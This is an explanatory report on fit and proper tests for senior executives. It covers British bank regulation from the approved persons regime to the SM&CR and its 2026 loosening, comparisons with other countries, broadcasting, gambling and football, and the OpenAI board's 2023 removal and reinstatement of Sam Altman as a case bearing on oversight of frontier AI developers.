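# Fit and proper tests for leaders of frontier AI developers

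## How Britain vets the people who run its banks

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. A few executives in each company decide what to train, how much to test it and when to release it, and their errors could harm many people who have never dealt with the company. Some writers on AI governance therefore want a public body to check the honesty and competence of those executives, as regulators already do in finance.

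Two regulators vet the people who run Britain's banks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety of banks and insurers. They took over from a single body, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), in April 2013. Both use a fit and proper test to assess whether a person has the honesty, competence and financial soundness to hold a senior post or control a regulated firm.

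Before an appointment, a regulator can vet a candidate, which means guessing how that person will behave. Afterwards, it can hold people to account by deciding who was at fault when something went wrong. The two tasks need different evidence. Britain's earlier system did both badly, and much of the present one is meant to fix accountability after the appointment.

### The fit and proper test

In *FIT 2 Main assessment criteria*, the FCA groups the evidence under three headings: honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness.

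The thirteen entries under honesty include criminal convictions (even spent ones, where the law permits asking about them), adverse findings in civil cases, past investigations by regulators or professional bodies, the insolvency of a company the person helped manage, dismissal from a position of trust, and disqualification as a director. The final entry is whether the person has been candid with regulators, the central issue in the FCA's case against Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays. A conviction does not automatically disqualify a candidate. The FCA considers how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened, how the candidate explains it and whether it is relevant to the job.

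To assess competence, the FCA considers whether the person meets the training requirements for the role, whether their experience and training suggest that they can do it, and whether they have enough time for it. To assess financial soundness, it looks at unpaid court judgments, bankruptcy and arrangements with creditors, but it does not count having little money against anyone.

The assessment also covers conduct in private life. Under the FCA's *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety*, updated in September 2026, dishonesty outside work is always relevant. Violence or sexual misconduct may be relevant if there is a material risk that the person will repeat it at work, or if it is serious enough to undermine public confidence. Firms generally need not monitor their employees' private lives, and people can lawfully express controversial views on social media without calling their fitness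 into question.

Most of this evidence concerns honesty, and much of it is in records that somebody can look up. Deciding whether a person can run a bank takes judgement, and the criteria give very little guidance on how to do it.

### The approved persons regime

From 2001 the FSA applied the test through the approved persons regime, under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. A firm needed the FSA's approval for anyone performing a "controlled function", which included directors, non-executive directors, chief executives and many less senior people. The barrister Andrew Green (2015) explained in *Report into the FSA’s enforcement actions following the failure of HBOS* that the burden of proof at the approval stage lay on the firm, which had to satisfy the FSA that its candidate was fit and proper.

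Once the candidate was in post, the burden of proof moved to the regulator. To fine someone, the FSA had to show it was more likely than not that the person had broken one of its seven Statements of Principle or had been "knowingly concerned" in a breach by the firm. Its own guidance also required it to show "personal culpability", meaning that the conduct was deliberate or fell below a standard that was reasonable in all the circumstances. A failure in the part of the business that the person ran was not enough. The FSA also had to issue a formal warning within two years of learning about the misconduct, a limit that rose to three years in June 2010 and to six in July 2014.

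The FSA could also make a prohibition order, which bans a person from working in some or all of the industry. No time limit applied, but the FSA had to prove that the person was not fit and proper. According to Green, people in the field widely accepted that this was harder to prove than misconduct, particularly when the allegation was incompetence rather than dishonesty.

### One penalty for HBOS

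HBOS, the bank that combined Halifax and Bank of Scotland, failed in October 2008. The government arranged a takeover by Lloyds, which then needed a £20 billion taxpayer bailout itself, according to Reuters. In the years after the collapse, the FSA penalised one HBOS executive, Peter Cummings, who had run the corporate lending division. It fined him £500,000 in September 2012 and also banned him. Moore (2012), in *Banker who left HBOS needing bailout is fined £500,000*, called the fine the FSA's highest yet for management failings and reported that the ban was for life. Green describes the ban as a partial prohibition, so it did not cover every role. The FSA publicly censured Bank of Scotland but did not fine it.

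Nobody investigated Andy Hornby, the group's chief executive, or Lord Stevenson, its chairman. In March 2010 the FSA decided against investigating Hornby even though it thought the legal threshold was met. Green judged both that decision and the scope of the whole exercise unreasonable. One former senior FSA employee told him that "the people most culpable were let off".

Green attributed this to an FSA severely overstretched by the financial crisis, and to its staff's belief that cases against senior managers were extremely hard to win, rather than to laziness. The law added to the difficulty because the FSA had to pick out one person whose conduct was plainly below standard, while strategy in a large bank emerges from committees over several years. Cummings ran a division with identifiable losses, which made it easier to bring a case against him than against the people above him.

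The time limit for fines had expired by the time Green reported in November 2015. The regulators could still seek prohibition orders, and in 2016 they opened new investigations into other former HBOS managers, gathering more than two million documents. In 2022 the FCA and PRA closed the cases without taking action. Their announcement did not make clear whether the evidence had cleared the managers or was just insufficient to prove a case against them.

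### Paul Flowers at the Co-operative Bank

HBOS was a failure of accountability after the event. At the Co-operative Bank the vetting itself went wrong.

Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister, joined the bank's board as a non-executive director in 2009, after an interview with two fairly junior FSA employees. He became chair the following year. The rules did not call for a formal approval at that point, but Clive Adamson, who ran the FSA division responsible for large retail banks, decided to see him anyway. Adamson described the meeting to the Treasury Committee's *Project Verde* inquiry (2014). He and two colleagues spent an hour or an hour and a half with Flowers. (He placed the meeting in May 2010, shortly before the appointment; the FCA dates the chairmanship from 15 April.)

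Adamson knew that Flowers had little understanding of banking. He said he had seen no other chair or deputy chair who was as weak on technical matters. But he thought the bank needed someone who could control its unwieldy board of 22, and he took comfort from an agreement that Flowers would appoint two deputy chairs with financial experience. Both deputies later voted against the bank's plan to buy 632 branches from Lloyds, but the rest of the board went ahead.

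That purchase collapsed in 2013, and a £1.5 billion capital shortfall emerged at the bank, The Herald reported. In November Flowers told MPs that the bank had £3 billion in assets, when it had nearly £48 billion, according to Channel 4 News (2013). In October 2014 the Treasury Committee concluded that the regulator should not have permitted the appointment, and called the approved persons regime "a narrow box-ticking exercise".

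Box-ticking is only part of the explanation, though. Adamson told MPs that a regulator would now have much the same information about Flowers but would reject him because it would insist that a chair have financial experience. If he is right, the FSA knew enough to reject Flowers in 2010, but its standard was too low. The process did have some effect. Adamson said that about one in ten candidates for senior posts withdrew between 2008 and 2011, and one in five over the next three years, usually because they expected to be refused. Those figures don't show how many of them would have made bad directors.

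The FCA eventually banned Flowers from the industry because of his conduct, not his grasp of banking. He had used a work phone to call a premium-rate chat line and a work email account to send sexually explicit messages and discuss illegal drugs, and he was later convicted of drug possession.

### What the Parliamentary Commission concluded

Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in 2012, during the scandal over traders' manipulation of Libor, an interest-rate benchmark. Its final report, *Changing banking for good* (19 June 2013), called the approved persons regime "a complex and confused mess". The Commission said the regime mostly controlled entry to a post and did little to hold people accountable for what they did in it. Senior bankers could plead ignorance or hide behind collective decisions.

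The Commission's main remedy was to assign every key responsibility in a bank to a named senior person. Boards could still decide things together and managers could still delegate, but that person would remain responsible. "A buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere," the Commission wrote. It wanted vetting to involve fewer but deeper checks, with the senior supervisors responsible for that bank using their own judgement. It thought periodic re-approval would be too onerous.

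The Commission also proposed reversing the burden of proof in some cases. If a regulator had successfully taken action against a bank, and could show that a senior person held responsibilities directly relevant to the failing, it could fine or ban that person unless they demonstrated that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the failing. The Commission also recommended a criminal offence of reckless misconduct in managing a bank, but warned that convictions would be difficult to secure.

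The Commission rejected some tougher-sounding ideas. The government had suggested a presumption that directors of failed banks should never hold such a post again. The Commission feared this would deter people who might rescue a struggling bank, and doubted it would have applied to most of the recent scandals, since many of the banks involved never formally failed. It also rejected a general power to suspend people while a case was pending, because suspension could ruin someone the regulator later cleared.

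### The Senior Managers and Certification Regime

The UK Government accepted the Commission's main recommendations, and Parliament legislated in December 2013. The resulting Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) began with banks in March 2016. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* notes that it now covers almost all firms that the FCA and PRA regulate.

The most senior roles, called senior management functions, include chief executive, finance director, head of risk and chair of the board. The regulator must approve candidates for these roles before they take up the post. A bank vets its ordinary non-executive directors itself and only has to notify the regulator of their appointment.

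Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, a document that records what he or she is personally answerable for. The firm submits it to the regulator with the application and has to keep it current. This requirement is probably the most important change in the regime. An FSA investigator looking at HBOS in 2009 had no such document. CMS Law-Now's *Investigations and enforcement column* (2015) predicted that managers would find it difficult to deny responsibility, so cases would depend on whether they had taken reasonable steps.

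The duty of responsibility gives the statement legal consequences. Section 66A of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* now contains three grounds for misconduct. Two resemble the old law and cover a person who broke a conduct rule or was knowingly concerned in a breach by the firm. The third is new and applies only to senior managers. A regulator can penalise them when the firm breaks a requirement in an area they are responsible for and they did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take.

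Parliament originally put the burden of proof for that ground on the manager. Under the 2013 legislation, once the regulator had shown a breach in a manager's area, the manager was guilty unless they could prove they had taken reasonable steps. Bankers and their lawyers strongly disliked this. In October 2015 the government announced that it would put the burden of proof on the regulator instead, according to a legal article on Mondaq. Parliament made the change in 2016, before anyone had tested the original version in a case.

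Some employees below the senior managers, such as traders and mortgage advisers, could still do serious harm to the firm or its customers. The regulator does not approve these employees, but their employer must certify once a year that each is fit and proper. In April 2026 the government announced that it would remove this requirement from statute as part of a wider loosening of the regime.

The conduct rules apply more widely still, to nearly everyone in a bank except people in support jobs such as catering and cleaning. Staff must act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence, be open with regulators, treat customers fairly and observe proper standards of market conduct. Senior managers have extra duties, such as keeping effective control of their area and delegating only to suitable people. The bank must tell its staff which rules apply to them and take reasonable steps to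 make sure they understand those rules.

A senior manager commits a separate criminal offence by taking or agreeing to a decision that causes the bank to fail, if the manager knew of that risk and their conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. The usual criminal standard of proof applies, as Actuarial Post noted in *PRA documents on whistleblowing and SII for insurers*, so a jury would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

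### An invented chief executive

In a hypothetical case, the board of a mid-sized bank wants Ruth Adeyemi, the finance director of a building society, as its chief executive.

Under section 60A of the Act, the bank must satisfy itself that she is fit and proper before it applies, as the law firm Saunders explains in *Will I pass the Fit and Proper test?* It runs a criminal records check, looks for bankruptcies and unpaid judgments, and asks her employers of the past six years for references. One former employer discloses that it disciplined her four years ago for signing off a regulatory return that contained a serious error. When the bank asks her about it, it learns that she did not know about the error at the time, has had training since, and has had no similar incidents. All of this counts in her favour under the FCA's guidance, and the bank decides to apply.

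The bank sends Adeyemi's application to the PRA, which needs the FCA's agreement to approve a bank's chief executive. The application includes a statement of her responsibilities, among them the bank's growth plan and the way it opens new accounts. Senior supervisors interview her about the bank's capital, its main risks and how she would handle a board that disagreed with her. If they were unhappy, they would probably say so, and the bank would withdraw her name before the regulators had to refuse it. The regulators could also approve her with conditions. The law gives them three months to decide, and they met that deadline in nearly every case in the latest quarterly figures that the FCA (2026) cites. Adeyemi gets the job, and from then on the bank must assess her fitness every year and tell the FCA if it sees grounds for withdrawing her approval.

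Two years later it emerges that the bank, in a rush to meet its growth target, has opened 40,000 accounts without finishing the identity checks that guard against money laundering. The FCA fines the bank and turns to Adeyemi. To penalise her under the duty of responsibility, it must prove on the balance of probabilities that:

- she was a senior manager when the breach took place;
- the bank broke a requirement that applied to it;
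- she was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred;
- she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

Proving the first three points only requires producing documents. Under the approved persons regime, the third might have taken months of argument about who on which committee had decided what, but her own statement of responsibilities now settles it.

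The dispute is therefore over the fourth point. If the head of compliance warned her in January about a backlog of checks, and she hired extra staff, asked for weekly figures and stopped opening accounts until the backlog had cleared, the FCA would struggle to prove its case against her, even though the breach was real and happened in her area. If she instead forwarded the warning without comment and left the sales target unchanged, the case against her would be strong, and she would face a fine, a public censure or a restriction on her approval.

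The burden of proof matters most when there are few records. Suppose the minutes show only that the board "noted" the backlog, and nobody can agree on what Adeyemi said or did next. Under current law, the FCA loses if it cannot show that she fell short, whereas under the version Parliament passed in 2013, she would lose if she could not show that she had acted. Either rule might lead a careful manager to keep better records, which protects the manager but might not protect the bank.

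The criminal offence does not apply, because the bank has not failed. To ban her, the FCA would need to prove that she is not fit and proper, and one episode of bad management might not be enough. Her position would be much worse if she told investigators that nobody had warned her and they then found the January email. The case would then be about her honesty, and Green observed that a ban is the obvious order for dishonesty.

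## What fit and proper tests have achieved in finance and elsewhere

Very few real senior managers have ended up in Adeyemi's position. That might mean the SM&CR has made bankers more careful, or that the regulators seldom use it. There is little evidence for either view, and a lot of it comes from the regulators themselves.

### Ten years of the British regime

The fullest assessment is the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA reviewed its own data, surveyed its supervisors, interviewed practitioners and advisers, and sent questionnaires to a sample of 140 banks and insurers. Of the 117 senior managers who answered the question on behaviour, 94% thought the regime had changed the industry for the better, as did 96% of the firms. Around 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

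It's hard to take those percentages at face value. The PRA supervises the firms that answered and had approved many of the managers, so respondents had little to gain from telling it that its reform had failed. The PRA itself advised caution for this reason. Reid objected in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey reached less than a tenth of the 1,500 institutions that the PRA regulates, but sample size is the smaller problem, because a survey of all 1,500 would have had the same bias. The FCA based its stocktake of the banking regime on interviews with 45 people at 15 firms and some outside bodies, and according to Worksmart's *FCA’s SMCR Stocktake Report* it did not validate the answers.

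Surveys of this kind are more useful for finding out what firms did than for measuring the effects. Nearly all the firms (97%) told the PRA that they had built the regime into their ordinary business to some degree, and some gave examples, such as better handovers between outgoing and incoming managers. A firm knows whether it has changed its handovers, but it is much less likely to know whether the change prevented a bad loan.

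The PRA also cited a survey in which the Banking Standards Board, an independent body, asked bank employees about their own employers. The share who agreed that senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is probably better evidence than the PRA's own survey, because junior staff have less reason to flatter the regulator. But the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime, and the mix of employees surveyed changed over those years.

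The PRA's application figures are hard to interpret. In the year to September 2020 it received 1,360 applications for senior posts and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98, or about 7%. It interviewed only about 5% of candidates and had never formally refused one. The withdrawal rate was lower than the one Clive Adamson reported under the approved persons regime. Firms may have become more selective about whom they put forward, or the PRA may have become easier to satisfy. The two sets of figures also cover different posts.

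Firms must tell the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules, whether by a formal warning, suspension, dismissal or pay cut. In about four and a half years the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers and 104 about certified staff, a total it called modest. There were about 7,850 senior manager posts. Yet between 2014 and 2018 firms reported nearly 400 risk events that had led them to cut a responsible person's bonus. The periods differ and not every bonus cut is for a breach of the conduct rules, but the gap suggests that firms were under-reporting disciplinary action.

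Penalties were rarer still. By late 2020 the PRA had opened investigations into 26 people since January 2016, and the cases it had finished mostly concerned conduct under the old rules. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020), using figures obtained by the consultancy Bovill, reported that the FCA had opened 34 investigations under the new regime by September 2020, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. Bovill unfairly compared these figures with the almost 50,000 firms under the regime, about 48,000 of which had joined only in December 2019.

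### Jes Staley and Carlos Abarca

The one person fined was Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays. In 2016 he tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague he had hired, although the bank was treating the letter as whistleblowing. In May 2018 the FCA and PRA fined him a total of £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. They did not find that he lacked integrity, so he kept his job.

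Staley lost his career in British finance over a different letter. In August 2019, after the death of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, the FCA asked Barclays how it had satisfied itself that there was nothing improper in Staley's relationship with him. Barclays replied in October that the two men had not been close and that their last contact was well before Staley joined the bank in 2015. Staley did not draft the letter, but he approved it. In emails from his years at JPMorgan, he had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, and the two had been in touch in the days before Barclays announced his appointment.

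In October 2023 the FCA published its decision to ban Staley from senior roles and fine him £1.8 million. He challenged it in the Upper Tribunal, which hears such cases afresh. In June 2025 the tribunal found that he had acted without integrity, upheld the ban, and reduced the fine to about £1.1 million.

The FCA could win this case because it could check two factual statements against emails. It did not have to show that Staley ran Barclays badly, or that his friendship with Epstein had harmed the bank. Even so, the ruling came more than five and a half years after the letter, and Staley had left Barclays in November 2021. The case is also poor evidence for vetting, because in 2015 a criminal records check and references from former employers would probably not have revealed the friendship.

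Carlos Abarca's case was about competence. He was chief information officer of TSB, a retail bank. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system. The data transferred successfully, but the services did not work properly, and many of TSB's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. The bank did not return to normal until December.

SABIS, an IT company in the same group as TSB, supplied the system and relied on dozens of subcontractors. The PRA found that Abarca had not made sure that TSB properly assessed whether SABIS could do the job, and that he had accepted SABIS's assurances that it was ready without enough scrutiny. In April 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling, for breaching the conduct rule that senior managers must take reasonable steps to make sure their area meets the regulator's requirements.

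The Parliamentary Commission had wanted cases like this, with a named executive, a defined area of responsibility and a specific list of steps he should have taken. But the PRA did not ban Abarca, and his fine was tiny compared with the £48.65 million the two regulators had fined TSB. They announced no penalty for any other TSB executive. The migration also involved a supplier and failed visibly on a particular date, unlike the lending strategy at HBOS.

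### The retreat of 2026

By the time the tribunal ruled on Staley, the government, the FCA and the PRA had set a target of halving the burden of the SM&CR to help the financial industry grow. HM Treasury received 58 responses to its 2025 consultation, and most supported cuts. Firms with many certified staff complained that they had to run thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. TheCityUK, which represents the industry, argued in *Our response to the HM Treasury, Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)* (2025) that the proposals did not go far enough to meet the target.

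The regulators began with changes that needed no new law. Most of those in the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) took effect on 24 April. A firm that unexpectedly loses a senior manager now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a successor. Previously, it had to obtain the approval within that time. Staff who do several overlapping jobs no longer need a certificate for each. Brusnahan reported in *FCA and PRA streamline and simplify senior managers regime* that the regulators expected this to cut the number of certification roles by close to 15%.

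The second round, which the regulators opened for consultation on 22 October, goes much further. It would end formal certification for about 139,000 people, though employers would still have to check that these staff are competent and suitable. For some senior management functions at banks, insurers and the largest other firms, firms would vet candidates themselves and then notify the regulator, instead of seeking its approval first. Senior managers appointed this way would still be subject to the duty of responsibility.

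The FCA estimates the saving at £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what firms spend complying with the regime, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). It projects a net benefit of £1.91 billion over ten years, after one-off costs of £61.7 million. The FCA acknowledges that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, which would raise risk. It is relying on firms' continuing duties and senior managers' accountability to contain that risk.

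The Co-operative Bank's capital shortfall equalled about six and a half years of the projected saving. Vetting would not have prevented all of that loss, and nobody knows how many such failures the current checks prevent. But even an occasional extra failure would cancel the saving.

Lawyers warned in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* that notification could let unsuitable people in. A minority of those who responded to the Treasury feared that a firm's headquarters might press it to accept a poor candidate, and that the regulator would lose its independent view of the appointment. Their concern seems right for the most powerful posts. A compliance department can turn down a mid-level candidate fairly easily, but would struggle to turn down the person the controlling shareholder wants as chief executive. The LMA, which represents firms in the Lloyd's of London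 market, by contrast wanted the changes sooner, as Recamara (2026) reported in *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&amp;CR overhaul*.

The changes to certification and pre-approval depend on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, according to Simmons &amp; Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). The bill passed to the Commons on 15 September and had reached committee stage by late November, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). The consultations close on 22 January 2027, and the FCA hopes to introduce the new rules in the second half of that year.

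### What other countries do differently

The European Central Bank has assessed the directors of the euro area's largest banks since 2014. It looks at experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time, much as the British regulators do. It also asks whether the board as a whole has the knowledge it needs, so it may accept a candidate for one board but reject the same person for another.

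American regulators rely less on vetting, and review new directors and executives in advance mainly at troubled or newly formed banks. Their main tool is an order under section 8(e) of the *Federal Deposit Insurance Act*, which removes a person from a bank and bars them from the industry. The regulator must prove misconduct, such as a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. It must also show a consequence, which can be an actual or probable loss to the bank, prejudice to its depositors or a gain for the person. Finally, it must prove personal dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety, so ordinary incompetence is not enough.

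The same statute lets a regulator suspend someone immediately, while the case is pending, if the bank or its depositors need protection. The person can ask a court to lift the suspension. Britain's Parliamentary Commission rejected a general power of this kind.

American regulators have excluded the head of a very large bank. John Stumpf ran Wells Fargo while its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In January 2020 he agreed to a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million penalty. He had already resigned in October 2016, so the ban prevented him from returning but did not remove him from the job.

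Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2024, puts more weight on pay. A firm registers its senior people with the regulators and decides for itself whether they are suitable. It must generally hold back at least 40% of their variable pay for four years, and reduce it if they fail in their duties. The employer can cut that money without proving to a tribunal that the executive is unfit to work in finance, so this penalty should be much easier to apply than a ban. However, the board has to be willing to apply it. Britain has had rules on deferred bonuses since before the SM&CR, and the PRA could not confirm that the SM&CR had led to more or bigger cuts.

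Hong Kong's securities regulator has required firms since 2017 to name a manager in charge of each core function, but only some of those managers need its approval. Singapore's central bank, in guidelines issued in 2020, asked firms to make clear who is responsible for what, but left most of the detail to them. Both regulators copied the idea of naming the responsible person, but not all of Britain's vetting.

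### Broadcasting, gambling and football

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, must remain satisfied that anyone holding a broadcasting licence is fit and proper. In 2011 it became clear that journalists at the *News of the World* had hacked many people's phones. The newspaper belonged to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation, which also owned 39% of the broadcaster Sky. Murdoch's son James had been executive chairman of the newspaper's publisher and chaired Sky until April 2012.

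Ofcom decided in September 2012 that Sky was fit to keep its licences. It found that James Murdoch had repeatedly fallen short of what it would expect of a chief executive and chairman. He had received an email in 2008 pointing to wider hacking and said he had not read all of it. But Ofcom did not think the evidence showed that he knew of widespread crime or took part in a cover-up, and Sky had a good record as a broadcaster.

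The trouble was partly that Ofcom was judging Sky rather than James Murdoch himself, and the penalty for failing the test would have been the loss of licences that served millions of customers. A regulator will need overwhelming evidence before it revokes a company's licences because of one director. Murdoch stayed on Sky's board and became its chairman again in 2016.

Gambling law avoids this problem by licensing people as well as companies. Under the *Gambling Act 2005*, senior managers at all but the smallest British operators need a personal management licence, and must satisfy the Gambling Commission of their integrity and competence to get one. The Commission can review, suspend or revoke that licence while the company carries on trading, so acting against one manager is much less disruptive than the action Ofcom had to consider.

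A controlling shareholder is harder to deal with because he may hold no management post. James Packer had left the board of Crown Resorts, an Australian casino company, but still owned more than a third of it when a public inquiry in New South Wales examined whether it should run a new casino in Sydney. In February 2021 the inquiry found Crown unsuitable, in part because criminals had laundered money through its accounts and because of Packer's continuing influence. The building was finished, but the regulator would not let gambling start. Several directors resigned, and Packer sold his stake to the investment firm Blackstone in 2022. The regulator didn't need a conviction against Packer because Crown had to show that it was suitable, and each month of delay cost the company money.

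English football shows how little a test can do when it mostly consists of a list of disqualifying events. In March 2014 the Football League blocked the Italian businessman Massimo Cellino from taking over Leeds United, because a court in Sardinia had found him guilty of evading import duty on a yacht. The barrister who heard his appeal allowed the takeover. The League's rule required an offence of dishonesty, and the Italian court had not yet published its reasons, so there was no proof that it had found him dishonest. The League disqualified him that December, after it received the reasons. By the following spring the conviction was spent under English law, so he could return.

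Roman Abramovich, who bought Chelsea in 2003, was a much more powerful owner. The Premier League disqualified him as a director in March 2022, but the British government had taken the harder step two days earlier by freezing his assets over his links to Vladimir Putin.

Parliament has since moved some of this power from the leagues to a public body. The *Football Governance Act 2025* created the Independent Football Regulator, which covers the top five tiers of the men's game. Before buying a club, a prospective owner must satisfy the regulator that they are honest and financially sound, and it also examines where their money came from. Existing owners do not have to reapply, but the regulator can test them if it has grounds for concern about their suitability, and can ultimately force them to sell. A new buyer therefore has to prove their suitability, while the regulator has to build the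 case against an existing owner.

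## OpenAI's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023

No regulator had to approve Sam Altman as chief executive of OpenAI, and none could ban him. Only the company's board could remove him. It did so in November 2023, but he returned to the job within days.

### The firing and the return

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities in every subject, benefits everyone. It restructured in 2019 so that it could raise capital, but the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation. Most directors were independent and held no equity, so in principle they could put the mission ahead of investors. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, later testified that such a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, as The Mendocino Voice (2026)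 reported. (He was a paid expert for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI.)

On 16 November four of the six directors signed a document dismissing Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo (who ran the website Quora), Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Helen Toner (a policy researcher). The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chair. The next day OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the board to do its job. The announcement gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

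That weekend OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would betray its mission. According to Sutskever's October 2025 testimony in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever also recalled a brief discussion of a merger in which Anthropic, a rival developer, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive.

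On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no vote on the board, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire Altman and every OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow him. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he was trying to save the company.

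The board agreed on 21 November to take Altman back. Altman testified that one of his conditions was a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

Nadella has denied demanding Altman's return and said that Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI. But in a text message that weekend, Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected D'Angelo's proposed board. If the message was accurate, Microsoft had a say in who would supervise Altman, even if it did not demand his return.

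### The allegations

Toner gave her fullest early account on a podcast in May 2024. She said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases engaged in "outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). That month she and McCauley wrote in The Economist that several senior leaders, whom they did not name, had privately complained of "a toxic culture of lying" under Altman.

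Much more became public through Musk's lawsuit. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the charity's mission in order to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had written a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, and began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear".

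Murati complained that Altman kept "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her most specific allegation concerned safety. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need review by the internal deployment safety board. Sutskever's memo covered what appears to be the same episode, involving the model GPT-4 Turbo and Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer.

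Other allegations were about what the directors had not been told. Toner said she learned of ChatGPT's release only when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral source. The directors also alleged that Altman had not been open about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour, and said the board had heard that others were copying his dishonesty.

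Several people accused Altman under oath, but their accounts were not independent of one another. Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Murati, and Toner said that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Sutskever didn't check the claims with Kwon or the other people his memo named. He said "it didn't occur to me". He also didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. He told the lawyers that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

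Murati described her concerns as "completely management related" and testified that she had wanted Altman to stay. She and Sutskever now run companies that compete with OpenAI, but Sutskever valued his remaining stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he had a strong financial reason not to damage the company.

### Altman's answers and the case against the board

*Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Altman told the court there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board". He called himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson. He did not accept that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

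The new board had already commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Taylor said he and his colleagues had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders, and Altman rejoined the board.

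The finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal does not fully exonerate him. A board can have good grounds for dismissing someone without being obliged to, and the summary includes no finding on whether Altman misled anyone. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's announcement had accurately described its reasons, so it evidently thought the directors sincerely doubted his candour. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

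WilmerHale was more critical of how the old board had removed Altman. It found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the removal either way.

The board's silence after firing Altman probably did as much damage. Staff had only one vague sentence of explanation when deciding whether to resign, and even Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Toner partly blamed Murati, who she said had not told her team how much her own complaints had contributed to the decision. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". But the board's plan was poor because it relied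 on Murati, its main witness, to publicly defend a decision she had never wanted.

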